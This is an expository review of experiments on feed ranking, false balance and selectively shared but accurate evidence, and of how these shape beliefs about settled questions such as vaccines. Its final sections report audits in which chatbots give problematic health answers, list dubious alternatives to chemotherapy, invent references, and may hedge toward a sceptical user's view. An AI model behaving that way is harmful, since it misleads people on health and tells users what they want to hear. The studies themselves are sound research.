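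In the best-known experiment, Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra, Jennifer Pan and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the ranked one. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time each day than those with the ranked feed (37% more than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more). On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political content by 15%. It also increased content from untrustworthy sources, about 2.6% of the feed, by 69%, and reduced uncivil content, about 3.2%, by 43%.

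Still, the team found no significant change in how far apart people were on issues, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics. The knowledge questions covered the election campaign and recent news, not science. The result is hard to interpret because the chronological feed was calmer but less trustworthy, and people spent less time on it. These changes could have pushed attitudes in opposite directions and cancelled out.

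A companion experiment, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Polarization didn't change. News knowledge fell among the participants, though the paper leaves some doubt about whether it would fall among users in general. Guess attributed the drop to the loss of posts from trustworthy sources, which reshares carry in greater numbers than misleading posts. Iyer reports that removing reshares had no detectable effect on how accurate participants thought various factual claims were.

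*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) also measured belief in false claims. For three months, the researchers demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. Among 23,377 users, these sources supplied 53.7% of the feed in the control group and 36.2% in the treated group. Most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources rather than the other side. Neither belief in false claims nor any of the other seven main outcomes changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each.

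In the divided group from earlier, half the people give a true claim a 95% probability and half give it 5%. Their answers have a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, so 0.12 standard deviations is about 5 points. On a question like that, the experiment would rule out a large change in average belief but not a change of a few points.

The change in exposure to falsehoods was tiny, though. Posts from sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation fell from 0.76% of the feed to 0.55%, which on a typical day meant 0.62 fewer posts out of more than 250. Removing less than one post a day was unlikely to change many beliefs. The experiment better supports the conclusion that like-minded sources in general don't keep people attached to false claims than the conclusion that false posts have no effect.

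Nyhan and colleagues offer other reasons for the lack of change. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, Facebook is one source of information among many, and people are hard to persuade during a bitter election. They also point out that reducing like-minded content may not have the opposite effect of increasing it.

In an experiment with a larger intervention, a team led by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Hunt Allcott recruited 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram. The team paid a random 27% of them to close their accounts temporarily, for the last six weeks before the election. Of all Meta's experiments, this one came closest to testing settled questions, because participants had to tell true statements from misinformation circulating about subjects such as COVID-19 and fraudulent ballots. People who left Facebook did slightly better on this test,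 by 0.042 standard deviations, but worse by 0.098 at recognizing recent news events. The first result was no longer statistically significant once the team adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. So Facebook may have made people a little more likely to believe false claims while keeping them better informed about the news. We can't tell from this experiment how much of either effect came from ranking.

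The project also tested removing political advertising for six weeks, which had no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarization, according to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

The control group in these experiments saw a ranked feed that differed from Facebook's usual one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes.

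Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. From election day, 3 November 2020, until early March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before. This period included 51 of the experiment's 91 days. They conclude that readers of the experiment's results may have wrongly inferred that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

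Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a comparison with a different ranking system might have produced different results. This addresses part of the criticism, but readers who didn't know about the emergency changes had no reason to think the caveat applied to the feed in the study.

Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78), roughly half the measured difference. This calculation is only a rough illustration because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden a larger effect of the changes.

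The dispute is more about what people saw than about what they came to believe. The finding on attitudes still holds for a comparison between a chronological feed and the ranking Facebook used that autumn. It may not hold for the ranking Facebook used in quieter months, when switching to a chronological feed might have done more good. This criticism applies less to Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, because both groups had ranked feeds and presumably received the same emergency changes.

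### Switching X's algorithm on

Everyone in Meta's chronological-feed experiment had already been using a ranked feed, so it could only test what happens when people stop. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both stopping and starting. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 who finished, about 85% said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

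Before the experiment, 24% of participants had used the chronological feed. The team moved some of them to the ranked feed, and this group became more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For participants who started on the ranked feed, moving to the chronological one made no significant difference. The table shows both effects in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
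|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

On the team's combined scales, switching the algorithm on moved policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations, views on the Trump investigations by 0.08 and attitudes to the war in Ukraine by 0.12. An effect of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 55th percentile. Party allegiance and affective polarization didn't change in either direction.

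The positive result comes from the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the question about Trump runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. The finding that switching the algorithm off did nothing is more certain because it comes from 3,759 people.

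Gauthier and colleagues suggest that switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects because of the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed users more conservative posts and more posts by political activists. Some users then followed conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. To test this, the team compared the chronological feeds of people who had started with that setting. Those who had spent the experiment on the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those who had never switched. A user who turned the algorithm off would therefore keep seeing much of what it had introduced.

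This could also explain Meta's results. If years of ranked feeds had already influenced which pages and groups people followed, three months of chronological order would leave most of that influence in place. An experiment that only removes ranking therefore can't show whether the algorithm had no effect or a lasting one.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence that opinions changed. The team had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started with the chronological feed, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to ranking. In the study, they were older, better educated and more active on X than the other participants. The asymmetry remained after the team adjusted for such characteristics, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire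 for control, could account for some of it.

A separate experiment in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports the claim that following an account can change a user's opinions. Researchers used paid quizzes to encourage young American adults to follow five video creators during the 2024 election campaign. Participants who followed progressive-minded creators moved to the left on policy, so the effect isn't limited to conservative material.

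Gauthier and colleagues found that posts by news organizations made up 27% of the chronological feed but 11% of the ranked one, which showed more activists and entertainment. This difference could affect users' knowledge, belief in factual claims and certainty, but the study didn't measure any of these. Any effect may also be different today because X has changed its ranking since 2023, although *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that the For You feed still amplifies political and right-leaning posts.

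### Moving hostile posts up or down

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that targeted only hostile political posts, whereas switching between two feeds changes thousands of posts at once. A browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed on X and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and biased judgement of politicized facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants saw.

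The experiment took place in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. It lasted ten days, and the team didn't change the feeds for the first three. In one part, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts that matched a participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

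Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. By the end, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The team compares these changes to about three years of the long-term growth in American partisan dislike. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but effects of similar size in opposite directions are more convincing than either alone.

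In brief surveys inside the feed, people shown fewer hostile posts reported being about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale, and those shown more reported being about 5 points angrier. These emotional effects were no longer detectable in the survey after the experiment. The team also detected no change in time spent, likes or reshares, so platforms may be able to demote hostile posts without losing much engagement.

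The first part of this experiment comes close to the test that would show ranking affects users, because it changed only the order of posts and kept the users and the pool of posts the same. Users' feelings changed within a week, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ranking merely reflects divisions people already have. But the comparison feed was designed to suppress hostility, so the result doesn't show how much more hostility X's own ranking produces than a neutral feed would.

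The experiment also didn't measure factual beliefs or certainty, which the sceptics' position on settled questions depends on. Piccardi and colleagues asked about feelings and emotions, even though one of the eight features they looked for in posts was biased judgement of facts. People who saw more posts with that feature felt colder towards the other party by the end, but the researchers didn't ask questions to test whether they also misjudged the facts themselves.

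Piccardi and colleagues changed affective polarization in one week, while Gauthier and colleagues did not in seven. The most likely reason is that Piccardi's team targeted the posts most apt to cause dislike, while turning on X's whole algorithm modestly changes how much users see of those posts, along with everything else in the feed.

### Recommended videos on YouTube

The best experimental evidence on YouTube comes from Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025). For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they built a platform that looked like YouTube and used real videos and recommendations from it. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

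In the first three experiments, participants watched a video and then chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Depending on the group, either two or three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched. Having three rather than two led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often.

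Opinions barely changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the two clear exceptions, both in the same study, were 0.03 and 0.05. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Yet the first video influenced moderates, whose views differed by two or three times that amount depending on whether it was liberal or conservative. So the videos could persuade people, but replacing one recommendation in four didn't change what they watched enough to change their opinions much.

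The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. Liu and colleagues had found no such escalation in YouTube's real recommendations, so they created their own sequences and assigned people to watch videos that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme. They conclude that more extreme recommendations had minimal effects on attitudes across all four experiments. They don't rule out effects from months of viewing, or on a small number of susceptible people.

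Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent users of the real YouTube. Nudging them towards balanced news changed what they watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues measured opinions on policy, trust in the media and feelings about the parties, but not factual belief or certainty. They also avoided some of the subjects on which factual belief and certainty would matter most. They considered vaccine scepticism, for example, but saw serious ethical problems in steering people towards it.

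### From opinions and hostility to settled questions

The experiments suggest that partisanship, hostility and knowledge can change independently, so a feed that makes people more partisan or hostile may not make them worse informed.

| Change to the feed | Political opinions | Dislike of the other party | Knowledge or factual belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook without reshares | No detectable change | No detectable change | News knowledge fell among participants, judgements of factual claims didn't change |
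| X ranked instead of chronological | More conservative | No detectable change | Not measured |
| X with fewer hostile posts | Not measured | Fell | Not measured |

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative rankings in a six-month experiment with 9,386 people. Those who received them showed slightly less affective polarization than the control group, which kept the platforms' own ranking, but no difference in news knowledge. Different kinds of knowledge can also change in opposite directions, since leaving Facebook made people worse at recognizing the news and, if anything, better at recognizing false claims. A two-degree change in warmth towards Republicans or Democrats therefore doesn't show whether anyone has changed their mind about vaccines.

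Gauthier and colleagues' result is more relevant because it shows that a feed can change what people think as well as how they feel. But someone who starts to rank immigration above health care hasn't made a factual error, and views on the Trump investigations depend partly on facts but also on loyalty and ideas about justice. The team chose such topics partly because opinions on them may be less rigid than party allegiance, which didn't change. A feed may change beliefs about a vaccine released last month as easily as opinions about the news, but a belief about vaccines and autism that someone has held for fifteen years may be as rigid as party allegiance.

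These experiments are also limited because they mostly compare averages, which can hide both uncertainty and disagreement. Suppose everyone in a group gives a true claim an 80% probability, and a new feed moves half of them to 95% and the other half to 65%. The average is still 80%, so comparing averages would show no effect. But the standard deviation has risen from 0 to 15 points, and the average Brier score has worsened from 0.04 to about 0.06. Nyhan and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing 272 effects within subgroups, such as people with different ideologies or levels of digital literacy, and found none that were significant. They would have missed a split along some other line. None of the teams reported how sure people were of a factual answer, so they would all have missed a feed's effect if it made people less confident without changing their answers.

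Better measurement would be fairly easy. Piccardi and colleagues already put a slider from 0 to 100 inside people's feeds to ask about warmth, and researchers could use the same slider to ask for the probability that vaccines cause autism. Choosing a treatment is harder. Researchers can demote posts that deny a settled answer, but few would be willing to promote them. For similar ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. If Gauthier and colleagues are right that a feed's influence persists after the algorithm is gone, an experiment that only demotes these posts could find no effect even where years of seeing them had made people doubt the settled answer.

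## How accurate but selected content keeps settled questions open

A platform that wants to protect a settled answer can demote or remove posts that deny it. This doesn't affect posts that are true but unrepresentative, such as a sound study that reached the wrong result by chance, or a news story about one unlucky patient. A person who sees enough of these can come to doubt or reject the answer without reading a false statement.

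### A propagandist who shares only real studies

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's practice of circulating independent research that suited it. In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that is slightly better. Those who favour the new treatment keep testing it, and all the scientists update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of colleagues in their network. Policy makers, who can also stand for the public, run no tests. They start sceptical, hear from some of the scientists and update in the same way. A propagandist reads every result and passes on to the policy makers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

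Suppose the new treatment works 60% of the time, and readers know only that the true rate is either 60% or 40%. Each trial has ten patients. A trial with k successes multiplies the reader's odds on 60% by

1.5^(2k − 10)

The table shows how often each result occurs by chance, and where one such trial would move a reader who starts at 50%.

| Successes among ten patients | Share of trials | Reader's belief in the 60% rate afterwards |
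|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 5.5% | 16% or less |
| 4 | 11.1% | 31% |
| 5 | 20.1% | 50% |
| 6 | 25.1% | 69% |
| 7 | 21.5% | 84% |
| 8 or more | 16.7% | 92% or more |

A reader who saw the results of all 100 honest trials would typically count 600 successes among 1,000 patients. The odds that the success rate is 60% would be about 10^35 to 1, which settles the question. But about 17 of the trials support the wrong answer, and the propagandist can share only those without changing any of the data.

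The outcome depends on how much other evidence the reader sees. If a reader gets the 17 unfavourable trials from the propagandist and learns of 20 typical trials directly from scientists, their belief falls from 50% to about 5.5%. If they learn of 30 directly, it rises to 99.5%. At roughly 24, it stays at 50%. A single propagandist could leave an audience divided rather than unsure, with well-informed people nearly certain of the truth and others nearly certain of the opposite.

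Weatherall and colleagues ran simulations with 4 to 50 scientists and a range of trial sizes and success rates. The policy makers' beliefs lagged slightly behind the scientists' when there was no propagandist. After a propagandist was added, the scientists often agreed on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the falsehood. Policy makers were harder to fool if they listened to more of the scientists or if the new treatment was much better than the old one. Adding scientists often made policy makers easier to fool if each still listened to the same number, because the extra trials gave the propagandist more stray results to share. Some of the effect came from policy makers counting a trial twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Removing this double counting weakened the propagandist's influence but didn't change the overall pattern.

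Small studies help the propagandist most. If the same 1,000 patients took part in ten trials of 100, there would be an 84% chance that no trial pointed the wrong way, leaving the propagandist with nothing to share. Weatherall and colleagues also consider a propagandist who pays for research and publishes only the convenient results. That propagandist does best with the smallest studies possible. In the example, with 1,000 trials of one patient each, the propagandist could publish about 400 failures without telling readers about the 600 successes.

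This limits what the model can explain about vaccines and autism, because studies of hundreds of thousands of children rarely give a wrong result by chance. But a news story about one patient is like a trial with one patient, and there can be many such stories even on a well-researched subject. Suppose one person in 10,000 in an age group dies in any two-week period. If ten million people in that group get a harmless vaccine, about 1,000 will die within two weeks of it. Each death could become an accurate story, while nobody writes about the millions who felt fine.

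### One study from each side

An editor who doesn't mean to mislead anyone can have a similar effect. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to follow the Fairness Doctrine, which in practice meant giving roughly equal time to different sides of a controversy. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who followed this rule and shared one randomly chosen result for each side in every round. Policy makers still approached the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and never faster.

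Readers eventually reach the right answer because results that favour the better treatment tend to be stronger as well as more common. In the ten-patient example, a typical reader would need about seven of the journalist's pairs to go from 50% to 95% confidence, compared with about two pairs of trials picked at random.

A stricter kind of balance would stop the reader from learning anything. About 11 of the 100 trials have exactly four successes, and about 25 have exactly six. Suppose a feed pairs each four-success trial with a different six-success trial. In each pair, the six-success trial multiplies the reader's odds on 60% by 2.25, and the four-success trial divides them by 2.25. A reader who began at 50% is therefore still at 50% after seeing accurate reports of 22 trials with 220 patients.

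In this example, strict balance leaves readers as sure as they were before, even if they began at 90%, so it can keep a question open but can't reopen it. That changes if a reader allows for a third possibility, that the treatment works exactly half the time and is no better than the old one. The 22 trials contain 110 successes and 110 failures, which fits that possibility best. A reader who first gave the three rates equal chances might call the evidence mixed, but they would be 98% sure of the wrong rate, 50%.

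A reader who knew how the feed chose its trials would avoid this mistake. Every pair has one trial with four successes and one with six, whatever the true rate is, because the feed picked the trials for those numbers. A pair is therefore no evidence for any of the three rates, and this reader would keep their earlier belief and look for evidence elsewhere.

They might even learn something from the number of pairs. If the treatment worked only 40% of the time, about 25 trials in 100 would have four successes. If a reader knew that there had been 100 trials and that the feed had used every one with four successes, they could see only 11 and work out that the odds favour 60% over 40% by at least 500 to 1.

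Feeds don't publish the rules they use to select content, so readers have to guess and can guess wrong. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that people could account for filtering when they update their beliefs, but warn that some reasonable-looking ways of discounting unreliable sources lead to lasting polarization. Experiments can test whether people discount selected evidence even when they know how it was selected.

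### What people conclude from two experts

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave people all the information they needed to correct for false balance. In his first set of experiments, Americans recruited online estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, five that critics liked and five that divided them. Everyone saw a count of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some people also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labeled as such.

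The excerpts made it harder to tell the two kinds of film apart, although the counts were still on the screen. In the version where people had to rate each excerpt before judging the film, they gave the good films an average of 84, compared with 89 from people who saw only the counts. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. The excerpts reduced people's ability to separate the films by 0.59 standard deviations in this version, and by about half that in the two versions where people could skim the excerpts.

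Another experiment, with 393 people, used statements about economics and the real answers of a panel of economists. One statement was that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars; 93% of the economists agreed and 2% disagreed. People who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the economists than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less inclined to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On questions that divided the economists, the comments made little difference. Showing the percentages before or after the comments didn't affect perceived agreement.

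Koehler suggests several possible causes. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know someone chose it because it was unusual. Seeing two sides may also draw their estimates towards the midpoint, or the conflict itself may make them feel less sure. His experiments don't separate these explanations. He also avoided subjects on which people have strong views, and he measured what people thought the experts believed. He cites studies of a settled question, in which Graham Dixon, Christopher Clarke and colleagues gave people newspaper articles about vaccines and autism. People who read articles presenting both sides thought the experts were less certain and more divided than people who read only the dominant view did.

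Stating plainly where the evidence lies seems to help. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp. Reading a contrarian's view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. People who then read a statement about the weight of the evidence showed no such drop, and some of their estimates and beliefs moved closer to the scientific view.

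This result and Koehler's finding that participants misjudged the experts even with the exact numbers in front of them can both be true, because they rest on different comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start by thinking 80% of experts agree. A contrarian article lowers this to 70%, and a weight-of-evidence statement then raises it to 88%. The final estimate is higher than the starting one, which fits Imundo and Rapp's result. But if people who read only the statement would have said 93%, the contrarian article still lowered the final estimate. Koehler made this second comparison, since everyone in his experiments saw the numbers.

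### Telling people how many experts agree

The largest international test of such statements is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues. Before reading about the consensus, the 10,527 participants estimated on average that 85% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. Average estimates ranged from 76% in the Chinese sample to almost 90% in the German one. The researchers then told some participants that the figure was 97% and gave a control group a different message.

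The effects are in standard deviations, and the last column shows where each would move someone who started in the middle of the group.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message | New percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54th |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52nd |
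| Support for public action | 0.02 (no clear effect) | 51st |

People corrected their view of what experts believe much more than their own beliefs about the climate. If false balance works the same way in reverse, it would mainly distort what people think scientists believe and affect their own beliefs less. That could still be enough to keep a question seeming open.

The message didn't backfire. People on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others, largely because they had started further from the truth. This is evidence against the idea that such people reject expert opinion as soon as they hear it, though it is easier to accept that scientists agree with each other than to accept their conclusions.

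Većkalov and colleagues recruited through social media, and 68% of the participants had a university degree. Many probably accepted climate change already, so their beliefs had little room to change. The message might have more effect on an audience that is unsure. But familiarity reduced its effect, so if a feed repeated the figure every day, each repetition would probably have less effect. The researchers also tried adding that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. This made people more confident in their estimates of how many experts think so, but it didn't increase their worry or their support for action.

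### Vaccine news on Facebook in early 2021

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to measure how much harm accurate but misleading news does on a real platform. Their study, published in *Science* in May 2024, covers the first three months of the COVID-19 vaccine rollout in the United States. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) gives their starting point, which is that content changes behaviour at scale only if it is persuasive and many people see it. They therefore estimated the two separately and multiplied them:

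change in intentions per user = Σ (views of a link × effect of one view) / number of users

VaccineNation describes two survey experiments that measured persuasion. In one, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to be vaccinated, both before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece of misinformation lowered willingness by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The other experiment used the same design with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles about vaccines.

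Other people rated the headlines for how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted they were, and for whether they suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted how much a headline lowered willingness to get vaccinated. False headlines lowered it more on average, but once the researchers accounted for how harmful a headline made the vaccine look, whether the headline was false no longer had a significant effect. It also didn't matter whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality website.

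The researchers used language-processing software and additional ratings to predict the effect of each of 13,206 vaccine links that people had publicly shared more than 100 times. According to Facebook's data, these links received 2.7 billion views in total. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of those views, or 0.3%.

| Type of link | Estimated change in vaccination intentions per Facebook user |
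|---|---|
| Flagged as misinformation | −0.05 percentage points |
| Sceptical about the vaccine but not flagged | −2.28 percentage points |

CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reports these estimates, which differ by a factor of 46. The small effect of flagged links follows almost directly from their small audience. They received 8.7 million views across 233 million American users, or about 0.04 views per user. Multiplying that by the 1.5-point drop from a debunked item in the survey gives a loss of about 0.06 points, close to the published figure.

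The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article headlined, in part, "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine." It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article acknowledged the cause of death was uncertain, but MIT Sloan notes most people on social media probably never read past a headline. Allen gives a similar example from politics in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was about military ballots found in the trash, mostly votes for Donald Trump. The story was true, but its headline left out that there were only nine ballots.

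The study supports the earlier finding that few people see much false content. It also suggests that some of the remaining doubt comes from headlines like the *Tribune*'s, which people could have seen without ever visiting an anti-vaccine page.

### How far to trust the estimate

Multiplying persuasion by exposure requires assuming that a headline has the same effect on Facebook as in a survey. Survey participants have to look at the headline and are asked about vaccination straight afterwards. People on Facebook may scroll past without reading it, or forget it by the time they can book an appointment. Adding up the views also requires assuming that someone's tenth alarming headline has as much effect as their first. These problems would make the estimated harm too large, but they apply to both flagged and unflagged links, so they affect the ratio between them less.

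People also don't always act on their intentions to get vaccinated. Allen calls the estimate that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated "back-of-the-envelope". A 2.3-point drop in intentions among 233 million users would be more than 5 million people, so the researchers presumably allowed for some who wouldn't have followed through.

The ratio of 46 depends partly on Facebook's existing moderation. The company reduced the reach of flagged posts. In December 2020 it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended this policy to vaccine misinformation in general (Broniatowski, 2023). Flagged links might have had a much larger audience without these measures. The result therefore shows that stricter action against the links fact-checkers had caught could have achieved little more, but not that platforms can safely stop moderating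 falsehoods.

The data also covered only links, not videos, photographs or plain text posts, so VaccineNation treats the estimated harm as a lower bound. The omission could affect the ratio in either direction. If false claims about vaccines spread mainly through videos and memes, the study understates their share of the harm. Some unflagged links may also have been false but never reached a fact-checker.

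The main difficulty in applying this result to beliefs about settled questions is that the survey measured willingness to be vaccinated rather than belief. Someone can put off a vaccination because they are unsure it is safe, because they are confident it is dangerous, or because they think it safe but unnecessary for them, and the survey question doesn't distinguish these reasons. The vaccines were also only months old, so beliefs about them were probably less fixed than beliefs about vaccines and autism.

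### Publishers, politicians and ranking

The *Tribune* chose the headline, users shared it, and Facebook's software determined how many people it was shown to. The study measures the combined result, so it can't show how many of the 54.9 million views the headline would have had in a chronological feed, and it isn't evidence that ranking itself raised doubt.

Ranking could have the same effect as the propagandist in the model if people engage more with results that go against the consensus. In the ten-patient example, a feed would have to show each unfavourable trial a little over five times as often as each favourable one to keep a reader at 50%. Mosleh and colleagues found that links to low-quality sites got 7% more engagement, which would be far too small a difference, though they measured the quality of websites and not whether a story supports the consensus. For stories about individual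 patients, the imbalance could easily exceed five to one, but most of it would arise before a feed ranks anything, because journalists don't report uneventful vaccinations.

Weatherall and colleagues tested something close to engagement ranking, in which a journalist published only surprising results. Under some settings, policy makers came to accept the wrong answer, but the researchers considered the results ambiguous because the outcome depended heavily on the number of patients in each trial.

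Ranking might reduce this kind of exposure. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, posts by news organizations made up a much smaller share of X's ranked feed than of its chronological feed. If most of the harm comes from mainstream headlines, a feed with less news would do less harm, unless activists repeat the same stories in their own posts.

Allen, Watts and Rand's method could measure how much of the effect on belief comes from ranking. Researchers would use a survey to estimate how each headline affects belief in a settled answer and certainty about it. They would then multiply each effect by the difference in views between ranked and chronological feeds, instead of by total views. If ranking raised the average user's exposure from two sceptical headlines to three, and each lowered belief by one point, ranking would account for one of the three points lost and the supply of headlines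 for the other two. The audit suggested earlier could supply the difference in views, since it would sort posts in both feeds by their stance on the settled answer.

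## What AI answers say about settled questions and what readers then believe

Williams and Matthews expect AI answers to pull people towards expert opinion. On settled questions, this can only happen if the answers are right and readers believe them, and researchers have tested both. One audit rated half of chatbots' health answers problematic, while another found that Google's summaries matched their sources on nearly nine claims in ten. Much of the difference comes from what the auditors asked.

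### Questions written to draw bad answers

HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in the journal *BMJ Open* by Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues. In February 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, meaning that a layperson who followed them without professional advice might plausibly choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, 30% of all answers were somewhat problematic and 19.6% were highly problematic.

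According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers designed the questions to push the models towards misinformation, and they accept that this may overstate how often ordinary users get bad answers. Open-ended questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Closed questions, a type that includes whether vaccines cause autism, produced the other nine. Many of the closed questions had one correct answer.

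The raters also looked for false balance. Particle.news' *Audit Finds Health Chatbots Frequently Mislead on Medical Advice* gives an example in which researchers asked chatbots for options better than chemotherapy. The chatbots often gave a brief warning and then listed herbal medicine, acupuncture and cancer diets. The request assumes that better options exist, and listing some supports that assumption even if every item has a caveat.

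The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. This may be because models do well where health agencies and medical journals have published a lot of text giving the same answer, but the audit didn't test that explanation.

ScienceAlert notes that the researchers tested the free versions available in February 2025, and that paid or newer versions may do better. It also argues that the audit resembles real use, because most people use free versions and few word their health questions carefully. The point about wording still holds, but the models are now almost two years old.

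Tests of newer models cover much narrower subjects. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* reported on 44 chatbot answers about a wrist injury. Raters found inaccurate or misleading content in eight, four from Microsoft's Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found none in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no potentially harmful advice from any of the four chatbots.

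AI answers still cite some references that don't exist. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a 2026 test on a common skin condition, found that the share of invented references ranged from 18.2% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A doubtful reader who looks up an invented reference has good reason to doubt the answer more, even if the answer is true.

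### When the user voices doubt

A chatbot that tries to please users might state the consensus to a neutral user but give false balance to a sceptical one. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The models answered questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, each written in versions where the user sounded neutral, worried, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. Cheon measured how often the 135,000 answers used phrases that assert the consensus, hedge, or present two sides.

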